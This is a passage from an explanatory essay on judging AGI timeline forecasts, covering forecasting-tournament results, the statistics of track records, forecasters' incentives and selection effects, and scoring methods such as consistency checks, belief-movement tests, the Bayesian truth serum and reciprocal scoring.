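Everything in the table happened, so a forecaster who gave every possible advance a 95% chance would look excellent on it, whatever they knew about AI. On the climate questions, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the specialists 60 times as much. The specialists were more optimistic about technology in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about these two climate technologies.

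### From short-range accuracy to long-range views

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore give an assessor no reason to favor one view of those risks because the people who hold it did better on the short-range questions.

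This is weaker evidence of no connection than it sounds, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which makes real correlations look smaller. The expected observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects real differences in skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reliability is 0.25 and the true correlation is 0.3. The expected observed correlation is then 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. The tournament therefore gives an assessor no reason to prefer either side's view of long-range risk, but better forecasters may still lean one way.

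The tournament also asked when "advanced AI" would arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote jointly with FRI, gives the superforecasters' median date as 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the specialists' median as 2046. To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, as well as tests of expert knowledge, programming and learning an Atari game. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the AI specialists gave 9%. Only five AI specialists answered that question, so replacing one or two of them could have changed their figure considerably.

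Hadshar warns of limited evidence that superforecasters keep their advantage on technical subjects or over long periods. The benchmark results support that warning and are a reason to move an estimate somewhat from 2060 towards 2046. They don't show how far to move it, because a forecaster who was wrong about how soon AI would solve Olympiad problems may still be right about how much more AGI requires.

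The LEAP experts' median date of 2050 for AGI may not need to be moved earlier too, even though FRI's previous participants underestimated AI. LEAP uses a different definition, and its members had already seen the results that surprised people in the tournament. If they have allowed for that surprise, an assessor who adjusts their date will count it twice. When the next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, assessors will be able to see whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight.

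### How many questions a record needs

An assessor can calculate how long a record must be before it separates two forecasters. Suppose that both answer the same questions and that she subtracts one's Brier score from the other's on each. As an illustration, let the better forecaster's average advantage be 0.02 and let the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is

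0.15/√*n*

For an advantage of 0.02 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors, so she needs

*n* = (1.96 × 0.15/0.02)² ≈ 216

questions. Even then she has only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Luck will push the observed advantage above or below 0.02, and whenever it falls below, the result won't be significant. For an 80% chance, she has to replace 1.96 with 2.8, which raises the number to 441.

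| True difference in Brier score | Questions for an even chance of detecting it | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 864 | 1,764 |
| 0.02 | 216 | 441 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 71 |

The standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic for forecasters who mostly agree. Ben and Cleo, the invented forecasters who sorted a hundred questions identically but differed in confidence, had average scores of 0.16 and 0.20. The differences between their scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.16, so 62 questions give an even chance of detecting Cleo's overconfidence. With a standard deviation of 0.15, two forecasters' average scores on the 38 resolved questions in FRI's tournament would have to differ by about 0.05 or more to show that one forecaster was better.

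Related questions increase the number needed. If the questions come in groups of ten on the same subject, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The 216 questions become about 605, which would take about thirty years at twenty questions a year.

Few AGI forecasters have a record nearly that long, so the assessor can rarely rank two serious forecasters by their scores. She can still use a short record to find large faults. If five out of ten predictions made with 95% confidence fail, that is strong evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster making independent predictions would do that badly less than once in ten thousand times. A short record is also more useful if its questions depend on the same core assumption as the AGI timeline. Someone who expects AGI soon because time horizons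 are doubling every four months should have a good record of forecasting time horizons, and their record on elections hardly matters.

When a forecaster has no useful track record, Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a willingness to make clear predictions that could fail, close contact with evidence, and little attachment to a single theory. They admit that judging these qualities means forming a subjective impression of someone else's subjective judgement. When experts disagree strongly, an assessor will often be unable to tell who is right.

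### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 and Dreyfus's attack on AI ten years later show how badly credentials can mislead. Shannon wrote the proposal with the mathematician John McCarthy; Marvin Minsky, who had worked extensively with neural networks; and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the IBM 701. Dreyfus had no comparable experience.

Yet Dreyfus was right about a great deal. He said good chess computers were still a long way off, and that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of ordinary language. He also stressed how much people rely on context, and on unconscious processes when they recognise objects. He noticed that early success in AI research led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he predicted that the pattern would repeat.

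A reader in 1965 had reasons to take Dreyfus seriously. He knew the research well, and much of what he said about human thought was testable. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reading an outsider's argument as if someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett, had written it, to see whether the name affects one's opinion. That might have helped AI researchers who were annoyed by Dreyfus's tone, but Armstrong and colleagues don't think it would have been enough, and they accept that most confident outsiders are wrong. They suggest only that the researchers of 1965 should have admitted that Dreyfus might be partly right and watched whether the cycle of excitement and disappointment continued.

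When Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014, nobody had fully achieved the abilities listed in the Dartmouth proposal. AI has since come much closer: language models answer examination questions and write programs, and AI systems have reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. This progress supports the proposal's conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but the forecast based on that conjecture, of a significant advance in one summer, was still wrong.

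It also counts against Dreyfus's most sweeping claim. He wrote that nothing could be done directly towards intelligent machines with the computers of his day, and that in the long run people should think of "non-digital automata". The systems that now write programs and solve Olympiad problems run on digital computers. His defenders can reasonably reply that these systems use a different method, since they learn from huge numbers of examples and nobody wrote the precise description of intelligence the Dartmouth group had in mind. But that reply doesn't support his claim about what digital computers could become.

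Dreyfus was therefore more accurate about the speed of progress, and the Dartmouth group now looks more accurate about how far it could go. The group's experience may explain the difference. Its members had seen computers do things that had once seemed to need human skill, so they had some feedback on what machines could be made to do. But nobody had programmed a machine to use language, so they had no feedback on how long that would take. This explanation comes with hindsight, and one pair of forecasts can't confirm it, but it fits what Kahneman and Klein say about feedback. Someone deciding in 1965 whether to expect useful results from AI within ten years should have listened to Dreyfus, but the Dartmouth group was the better guide to whether digital computers could ever do such things.

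## Judging the forecaster's incentives

When a forecaster's record is too short to show much about their reliability, people often look at motives instead. They say that a chief executive who expects AGI in two years is raising money to build it, or that a critic who expects it in fifty has built a career on that view. An assessor can use such remarks if she separates the effects of incentives from those of selection. Incentives change what forecasters say, and sometimes what they believe. Selection affects whose forecasts the assessor hears, so the group she hears from can be biased even if every member is honest.

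Selection can skew the forecasts an assessor sees even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose people's honest forecasts of when AGI will arrive follow a bell curve centred on 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years. If only those who expect AGI before 2050 go to work on it, the average forecast among AGI researchers will be 2042. If a newspaper asks ten people at random and quotes whoever gives the earliest date, the quoted date will average about 2035. Questioning the researchers' sincerity would not help. The assessor needs to hear from the people who chose other work and the nine people the newspaper didn't quote.

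The table gives the direction in which each influence would push a forecast if nothing opposed it.

| Influence | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AI, or raising money to build it | Earlier | Higher |
| Selling something AI might replace | Later | Higher |
| Seeking research funds | Soon enough to matter, too late to be checked | Little effect |
| Wanting governments to act on AI | Earlier | Higher, since officials may ignore a hedged warning |
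| Wanting governments to leave AI alone | Later | Higher |
| Protecting a reputation | Close to what the person said before | Higher after a bold public claim, lower for someone with much to lose |
| Hoping to benefit personally | Earlier | Higher |
| Selection by who enters the field | Earlier among people building AGI | Higher |
| Selection by who speaks and whom the press quotes | Towards either extreme | Higher |

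One person can belong in several rows of the table. An executive gains from predicting an early date when he talks to investors and a late one when he talks to legislators who might regulate him, so the assessor should note the audience for each forecast.

### What a motivated claim is worth

A claim is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it anyway. As an illustration, suppose an assessor gives a 20% chance that a certain laboratory will build AGI within three years. Its chief executive then announces that it will. She thinks there is a 90% chance he would say so if it were true and a 60% chance he would say so if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and her new odds are

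(0.2/0.8) × 1.5 = 0.375

which is a probability of 27%. Now suppose that the claim comes instead from a researcher who has nothing to gain from it and rarely makes such claims. The assessor thinks there is a 60% chance he would make it if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. The ratio is 6, the odds become 1.5 and her probability rises to 60%. The researcher is less likely than the executive to announce a true breakthrough, but his announcement is worth much more because he so seldom announces a false one.

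With the same figures, if the executive is asked and declines to make the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.4 and the probability that the claim is true falls from 20% to about 6%. If the researcher declines, it falls only to 10%.

Agreement among people with the same incentive adds little evidence. If five executives would all make the claim to attract investors, the assessor learns little more from five of them than from one. Multiplying five ratios of 1.5, which would bring her estimate to 65%, would overstate the evidence. She can estimate the 60% better by counting how often executives in the same position have made similar claims that failed.

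### Optimism among specialists

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) uses a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998 to test whether the most specialised experts are also the most optimistic. Both were Delphi surveys, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The participants also rated their own knowledge of each topic.

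People who claimed more knowledge were more optimistic. Among those who rated their knowledge highest, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, particularly about whether an innovation would be realised and who could lead in exploiting it. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the work and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to adopt it. The optimism was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, where adoption is presumably more of the difficulty.

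The Austrian survey was only four years old, so the study can hardly have relied on outcomes. The specialists may therefore have been right and the others too gloomy, although the studies of past forecasts make that less likely. The pattern could also reflect selection rather than incentives, because people who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to specialise in it. Tichy recommends panels that mix specialists with less specialised experts from different kinds of employer, a remedy that works for either cause.

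### Error or lie

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated cost of 258 transport projects at the time of the decision to build with the actual cost at completion, both in constant prices. The actual cost was higher in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

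Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters gain experience. The errors they studied did neither, and they concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying", in which promoters win approval with a low estimate and add the missing costs later. The difference between railway and road estimates fits this account. In the United States, most highway money is distributed by formula, so a road agency with a fixed budget wants accurate estimates, while railways more often have to win a vote. But the researchers called this reasoning speculative, and they did not claim final proof of lying, which would require asking many forecasters about their intentions.

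Sincere optimism would also produce errors on one side, and so would choosing projects by their estimated cost, even if the estimates were unbiased. In an invented example, five rival projects would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate each cost with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the government builds the project with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about $77 million and the overrun will be about 30%. The example shows that an overrun of 28% can occur without anyone lying, though not that real overruns arise this way.

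Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui reject the original study more completely. Quoted in TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they say that its sample is unrepresentative, that its starting point for measuring overruns is ambiguous, and that no evidence supports delusion and deception as the main causes of overruns. But they accept that overruns are common and that deception sometimes influences the first cost target.

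Flyvbjerg later proposed in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) that political motives are likely to be the main source of bias in large, strategically important projects that top managers are watching, with sincere optimism playing a smaller part. This is a proposition rather than a measured result, but it implies more reason to suspect deception in a company's date for AGI than in an engineer's date for a routine product.

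An assessor can sometimes correct a biased forecast without knowing the forecaster's motive. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes a forecast for a tram line in Edinburgh that started from the outcomes of similar projects, which already reflect whatever optimism or deception affected them. If past railways overran their estimates by 45%, an estimate of $1 billion becomes $1.45 billion whether the promoter is hopeful or dishonest. Nobody can correct a laboratory's date for AGI this way, because no laboratory has yet built AGI, and so there is no actual arrival date to compare with a forecast.

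### The Maes-Garreau law

A forecaster's personal hopes are harder to observe than financial interests, but one theory about their effect is precise. It holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named it the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

To test the law, Armstrong and Sotala subtracted the year of each predictor's expected death from the predicted year of AI, so a perfect match with the law would give zero. Of the 55 predictions, 12 fell within five years of zero. About nine would have done so if the differences had been spread evenly from 30 years before expected death to 30 years after. Chance alone would then produce 12 or more about one time in five, so the data don't support the law.

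Even a much closer match would have been ambiguous, because a 50-year-old who expects to live to 80 and thinks for ordinary technical reasons that AI is thirty years away would fit the law perfectly. The test also doesn't rule out a weaker effect, in which hope leads people to predict earlier dates without placing them at the end of their lives. A better test of that effect would ask people of different ages in the same year when they expect AI, and check whether older people give earlier dates.

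Armstrong and Sotala contrast the law with a theory based on careers. A researcher who says AI is 15 to 25 years away gains credit for working on something important, and nobody can prove him wrong while he still needs it. Predictions do cluster in roughly that range, but this only weakly supports the theory, because a sincere forecaster can also keep giving a date the same number of years away.

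### AGI researchers and everyone else

Selection should make people who work on AGI expect it sooner than people who don't. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted past predictions by the forecaster's occupation and found this difference. The table combines its medians for predictions made since 2000 with the percentages from Armstrong's corrected analysis, also published by AI Impacts.

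| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers' median predicted date was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. AI Impacts suggests that some groups may know more, or that their predictions may be biased, for instance because the people most optimistic about a field are the ones who enter it. Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. The dates in this database have a standard deviation of about 26 years. If they followed a bell curve and only the half of forecasters with the earliest dates joined a field, that field's average date would be about 21 years earlier than the average for all forecasters.

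Most of the futurists don't build AI, yet they were as optimistic as the AGI researchers, so people can predict an early date without inside knowledge. Selection may also have made the "others" look too pessimistic, since a philosopher or journalist with no strong view on AI has little reason to publish a date. The groups are small and the predictions span at least 12 years, so the medians are rough. To separate the effects of knowledge and selection, someone would have to record people's forecasts before they enter the field and again after several years in it.

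A reader commenting on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objects to citing, without a caveat, surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind staff who work on long-term AI. The reader compares this to concluding that most philosophers believe in God because most specialists in the philosophy of religion do.

### Laboratories, safety organisations and sceptics

Leaders of AI laboratories have the most obvious incentive to exaggerate. *The Economist*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that some of the grandest claims may be made "with at least one eye on marketing". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, a prediction that most of the panel's 339 experts reject. Readers are also more likely to see the leaders' forecasts in the press, because the leaders have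 what Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* calls the "loudest microphones".

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, so working in the industry doesn't seem to be enough to make someone forecast a very early date. The leaders' dates may reflect their greater need for capital, the kind of person who founds a laboratory, or knowledge of unreleased models. The last possibility is a reason to give their forecasts some weight and to ask for evidence that outsiders can examine.

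In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) also found that forecasts vary more within groups than between them. On average, economists gave slow AI progress by 2030 a probability of 39%, and superforecasters gave it 45%. Among AI experts, the middle half of answers ranged from 16.5% to 60%. The groups differed more when asked to assume rapid progress. The median AI expert then expected annual economic growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s, compared with 3.5% for the median economist. This is consistent with Tichy's finding that specialists underestimated the difficulty of adoption, but economists may equally be underestimating an unfamiliar technology.

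Safety organisations gain donations and political attention if advanced AI seems close and dangerous, which pushes their dates earlier and their estimates of risk higher. A failed early date can also damage their credibility, so the incentive is weaker for dates that will soon be checked. Their funders also have influence through the questions they choose to pay for. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra when she wrote the biological anchors report, and it helped fund LEAP, AI Impacts, and Karger and colleagues' survey, so these sources are less independent than they look. But they have not all produced the short timelines that a funder worried about AI might want. LEAP's experts put AGI in 2050, and Karger and colleagues' economists gave rapid progress by 2030 only a 14% chance.

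Sceptics have incentives too. A scientist with a rival approach to AI gains if funders think language models are reaching their limits, and a well-known critic such as Marcus would damage his reputation by changing his mind. Commercial interests can also favour late dates. Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasting, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to a summary of when superforecasters expect AI to beat them. The company says that the full report differs greatly from the summary. It would lose customers if AI could replace its forecasters, but an assessor can compare the summary with the report and decide whether the complaint is fair.

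### The criticism of AI Impacts

Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists a $345,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Open Philanthropy and some other backers of AI Impacts support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats advanced AI as a major threat. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers see a link between such funding and the survey's questions about human extinction.

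Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the survey still left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

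Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers worry about extinction. She conceded that a complaint about belonging to a movement is hard to answer, but said her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think and that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to destroy humanity. Her team had also invited more people and covered more conferences than before.

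Her article is some evidence of open-mindedness, but it doesn't rebut Dietterich's objection, which is the strongest because anyone can check it by reading the questions. His objection mainly concerns the risk estimates, some of which assume the machine is built. The survey's dates are more vulnerable to selection bias, since about 20,000 researchers received invitations and only roughly one in seven answered. The effect could be large. If respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an average 50% chance by 2047 and everyone else would have said 40% (an invented figure), the average for the whole field would be about 41%.

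Surveys on topics other than extinction also get low response rates. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) completed the eight-hour survey. They reweighted the economists by experience and region, but they could not reweight by the beliefs of people who didn't reply, because those beliefs are unknown.

### Tests of sincerity

A bet gives a forecaster a reason to state what he believes. Someone who expects AGI soon may not want a bet that pays out when it arrives, because money might matter less to him by then, so the doubter can pay first. Suppose she gives him $1,000 now and he must repay $3,000 in ten years if nobody has built AGI. At 5% interest, her $1,000 would grow to about $1,629 by then. He profits on average only if the chance of having to repay is below 1,629/3,000, or about 54%, so accepting implies that he thinks AGI has at least a 46% chance of arriving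 within ten years. But if he would otherwise have to borrow at 12%, he should accept whatever he thinks about AGI. A $1,000 bet also reveals almost nothing about the beliefs of an executive whose company gains far more from the publicity.

How much a forecaster's spending reveals about their beliefs also depends on the possible payoff. Meta's spending on superintelligence is better evidence of belief than Mark Zuckerberg's remark, reported by Gizmodo, that superintelligence is "in sight". But if success would be worth twenty times the outlay, a 5% chance is enough to justify it, and much of the computing equipment would be useful even if the effort failed.

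The assessor can also compare what a forecaster says in public with what he says in private or assumes in his plans. If a company tells customers to expect AGI in 2028 but assumes ordinary sales growth until 2032 in its internal budget, it probably believes the budget. The assessor should be careful with leaked remarks, since whoever leaked them chose which ones to release.

Statements against interest are often the easiest to find. The AI Futures Project paid critics who found faults in its model and published corrections that moved its forecast dates later. OpenAI released the research data that Naam used to argue that AI lags METR's trend on real work. Neither disclosure helped the case for early AGI. Other statements only appear to go against interest. Karger and colleagues cite a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five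 years. Such a warning invites regulation, but investors can also read it as a claim that the product can do many jobs.

All these tests concern sincerity, and a sincere forecaster can be wrong. A motive also doesn't refute an argument, so Marcus's objection to METR's 50% success rate is equally good whoever makes it. Once the assessor has checked part of an argument herself, the author's motives should hardly affect her opinion of that part. They still matter for what she has to take on trust, such as unpublished results, the choice of evidence, and the author's intuition.

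## Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Forecasters have a reason to be honest and careful if someone is going to score them, but the Brier score cannot be calculated until the outcome is known. Four kinds of method use a substitute for the outcome. An assessor can compare a forecast with the forecaster's other probabilities, with earlier versions of the same forecast, or with other people's answers. The assessor can also look for an event in the next few years that would help distinguish between rival forecasts.

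### Whether the probabilities fit together

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. Asked separately, he says the chance is 45% if governments don't pause AI development and 10% if they do, and that there is a 70% chance of no pause. Those answers imply

0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.345

or 34.5%. At least one of his four figures must be wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't reveal which. He could keep the 40% by cutting the chance of a pause from 30% to about 14%, or by raising the 45% to about 53%. The assessor should ask which he would change, since people usually give up the figure they have thought about least.

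If he accepted bets at all these odds, someone could make money from him whatever happened. She sells him, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035. She also agrees to buy an identical ticket from him, for 45 cents if there is no pause and 10 cents if there is one. The tickets cancel out, so she loses 5 cents if there is no pause and gains 30 cents if there is one. She also bets 24.5 cents that there will be no pause, which at his odds returns 35 cents if she wins. Either way she gains 5.5 cents, which matches the 5.5-point gap between his stated and implied probabilities.

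*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. The researchers gave eight language models sets of related questions and applied ten checks to the answers. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles and had all already resolved, so they could also calculate the models' Brier scores. The table gives five of the checks. A positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate. Each range covers two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency.

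| Check | What must hold | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| Consequence | If A guarantees B, then B is at least as likely as A | 0.21 to 0.52 |
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and not impossibly unlikely | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Conditional | The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.69 to 0.92 |
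| Expected evidence | The chance of A is the weighted average of its chances with and without B | −0.11 to 0.77 |

The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy. The example about a pause uses the expected-evidence check, which was much less dependable, so an assessor shouldn't give that failure much weight. With all ten checks combined, the correlation with Brier scores was between 0.49 and 0.85. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of this correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. But the models' error rates on the MMLU exam questions had correlations of only 0.38 and 0.55 with their Brier scores, lower than those of the combined consistency measures on the same forecasting questions.

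Inconsistency was a sign of poor forecasting, but making a model more consistent did not make it more accurate. The researchers built a program that asked a model several related questions and replaced its answers with nearby ones that were consistent with each other. The new answers did better on the checks the program had targeted, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in the Brier score.

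A forecaster can also pass most of the checks without knowing anything. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten, including three of the five in the table besides negation, but fails the conditional check because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may partly explain why the conditional check is more informative than the others.

All this evidence comes from language models answering questions that resolved within months. A person who sees the related questions side by side can use arithmetic to make the answers consistent, so an assessor should ask them on different days and in different words. The same person should also answer all of them. In the AI Impacts surveys, different people gave the two automation dates.

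### How the forecast has moved

If a forecaster keeps revising a probability, an assessor can test the revisions before the question resolves. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed that a rational forecaster's beliefs should move, on average, exactly as much as his uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in his probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

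The proof is short. Suppose the forecaster is now at *p* and will be at *q* after the next piece of evidence. If he expected *q* to be higher than *p* on average, he should have raised *p* already, so the average of *q* must equal *p*. The expected squared change is therefore

E[(*q* − *p*)²] = E[*q*²] − *p*²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

*p*(1 − *p*) − E[*q*(1 − *q*)] = E[*q*²] − *p*²

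which is the same. This is true of every revision, so it is true of the total.

A hypothetical forecaster moves from 20% to 50%, down to 30% and then up to 60%. His movement is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.22, and his uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.24. He has changed his mind a great deal and is less certain than when he began, which suggests he overreacts to news.

One such path proves little, because a rational forecaster can also meet evidence that points one way and then the other. From 20%, he will reach 50% at most 40% of the time, since anything more would push his average above 20%. By the same reasoning, he will then fall back to 30% at most 71% of the time, and from there climb to 60% at most half the time. Swings this large could therefore happen to a perfectly rational forecaster in up to

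0.4 × 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14

or 14% of cases. To learn more, the assessor needs many questions. Suppose that a forecaster's movement exceeds his fall in uncertainty by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between questions. After 25 independent questions the excess is only 1.25 standard errors above zero, but after 100 it is 2.5, which would be hard to put down to luck.

Too little movement is also a fault. When a forecaster goes from 50% to 90% in four equal steps, his squared changes add up to only 0.04, while his uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a forecast p, falls by 0.16. If he does this on many questions, he is probably reacting too slowly, and anyone who noticed the pattern could predict his next revision.

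Overreaction and underreaction can cancel out in an average. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster who did both could have an average excess of movement over uncertainty reduction near zero. A forecaster who never revises also passes, since his movement and his reduction in uncertainty are both zero.

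Metaculus's questions about when AGI will arrive are an obvious place to try the test, because they have long histories of revision. But their headline figure is a median date, and the test requires the probability of a fixed event. If the median moves from 2042 to 2032, the assessor has to work out how much the probability of, for example, AGI by the end of 2035 has changed. Metaculus forecasters enter full probability distributions over dates, so she should use those if she can get them. If she has only the medians, she has to assume a shape for the distribution.

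The medians in the next table are invented. The probabilities are based on an assumed lognormal distribution of the wait for AGI, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in the logarithm of the wait.

| Date of forecast | Median arrival | Chance by end of 2035 | Chance by end of 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | January 2042 | 34.6% | 77.1% |
| January 2024 | January 2032 | 67.4% | 95.6% |
| January 2026 | January 2034 | 59.8% | 94.9% |

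For 2035, movement is 0.11 and uncertainty rises by 0.01, so the forecasters appear to overreact. For 2060, movement is 0.03 and uncertainty falls by 0.13, so the same revisions make them appear too slow to update. An assessor who picked the date after seeing the results could support either criticism, so she should choose it beforehand or report several dates. A single Metaculus question supplies only one path, however long its history. A second AGI question adds little because the same news moves both. Some of the movement may also come from a change in who is forecasting.

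### Scoring people against each other

The next two methods score a forecaster by comparing his answer with other people's. Both are meant to reward honest answers to questions that nobody can settle yet.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each person for their own answer and for the share of people they think will give each answer. Answers score highly if they turn out to be more common than the group predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it, and the method relies on this tendency, which Prelec describes in Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004). An expert who privately doubts that AGI will arrive by 2035 will therefore expect doubters to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so "no" is her best answer even if she thinks she is in the minority.

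Someone who gives answer *k* scores

log(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

where *x*ₖ is the share of people who gave answer *k*, and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The second part rewards good predictions. It adds up over all the possible answers *j*, *p*ⱼ is the person's own prediction for each, and α sets how much this part counts.

Suppose ten experts say whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and seven say yes. Each of the seven predicts that 85% will say yes and 15% no. Each of the three who say no predicts 65% yes and 35% no. With natural logarithms and α = 1, their scores are as follows.

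| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score for answer | Score for prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 78.4% | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| No | 30% | 19.3% | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.43 |

The minority scores higher because "no" was more common than the experts had predicted. The formula doesn't use the date AGI arrives, so the experts would get the same scores whether it came in 2030 or never. The method rewards people for reporting what they believe. If all ten were misled by the same benchmark, honestly reporting their mistaken belief would still earn a good score. Prelec's proof that the method rewards honesty also assumes a large group whose members began with the same expectations, which is a strong assumption for AI forecasters.

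Surprisingly common answers are sometimes correct as well as honest. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong, so "no" is more common than the group predicts. This works because some people know the answer and know that others don't, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about the date of AGI.

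A simpler method, reciprocal scoring, divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). This might work because, if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 11/15*).

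Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing might settle on a poorly researched answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they agree on any of these numbers, nobody gains by being the only one to change. The answers that took less work are no longer safe if one forecaster is known to work hard and the others expect that working hard would lead them to the same answer as hers.

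To test the method in practice, the researchers recruited 1,284 people online in early June 2021. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had its prizes drawn at random. The table shows median errors on a standardised scale, where more negative numbers are better.

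| Group | Error of central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both beat the control group. Across the full range of forecasts, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, ordinary scoring did slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant.

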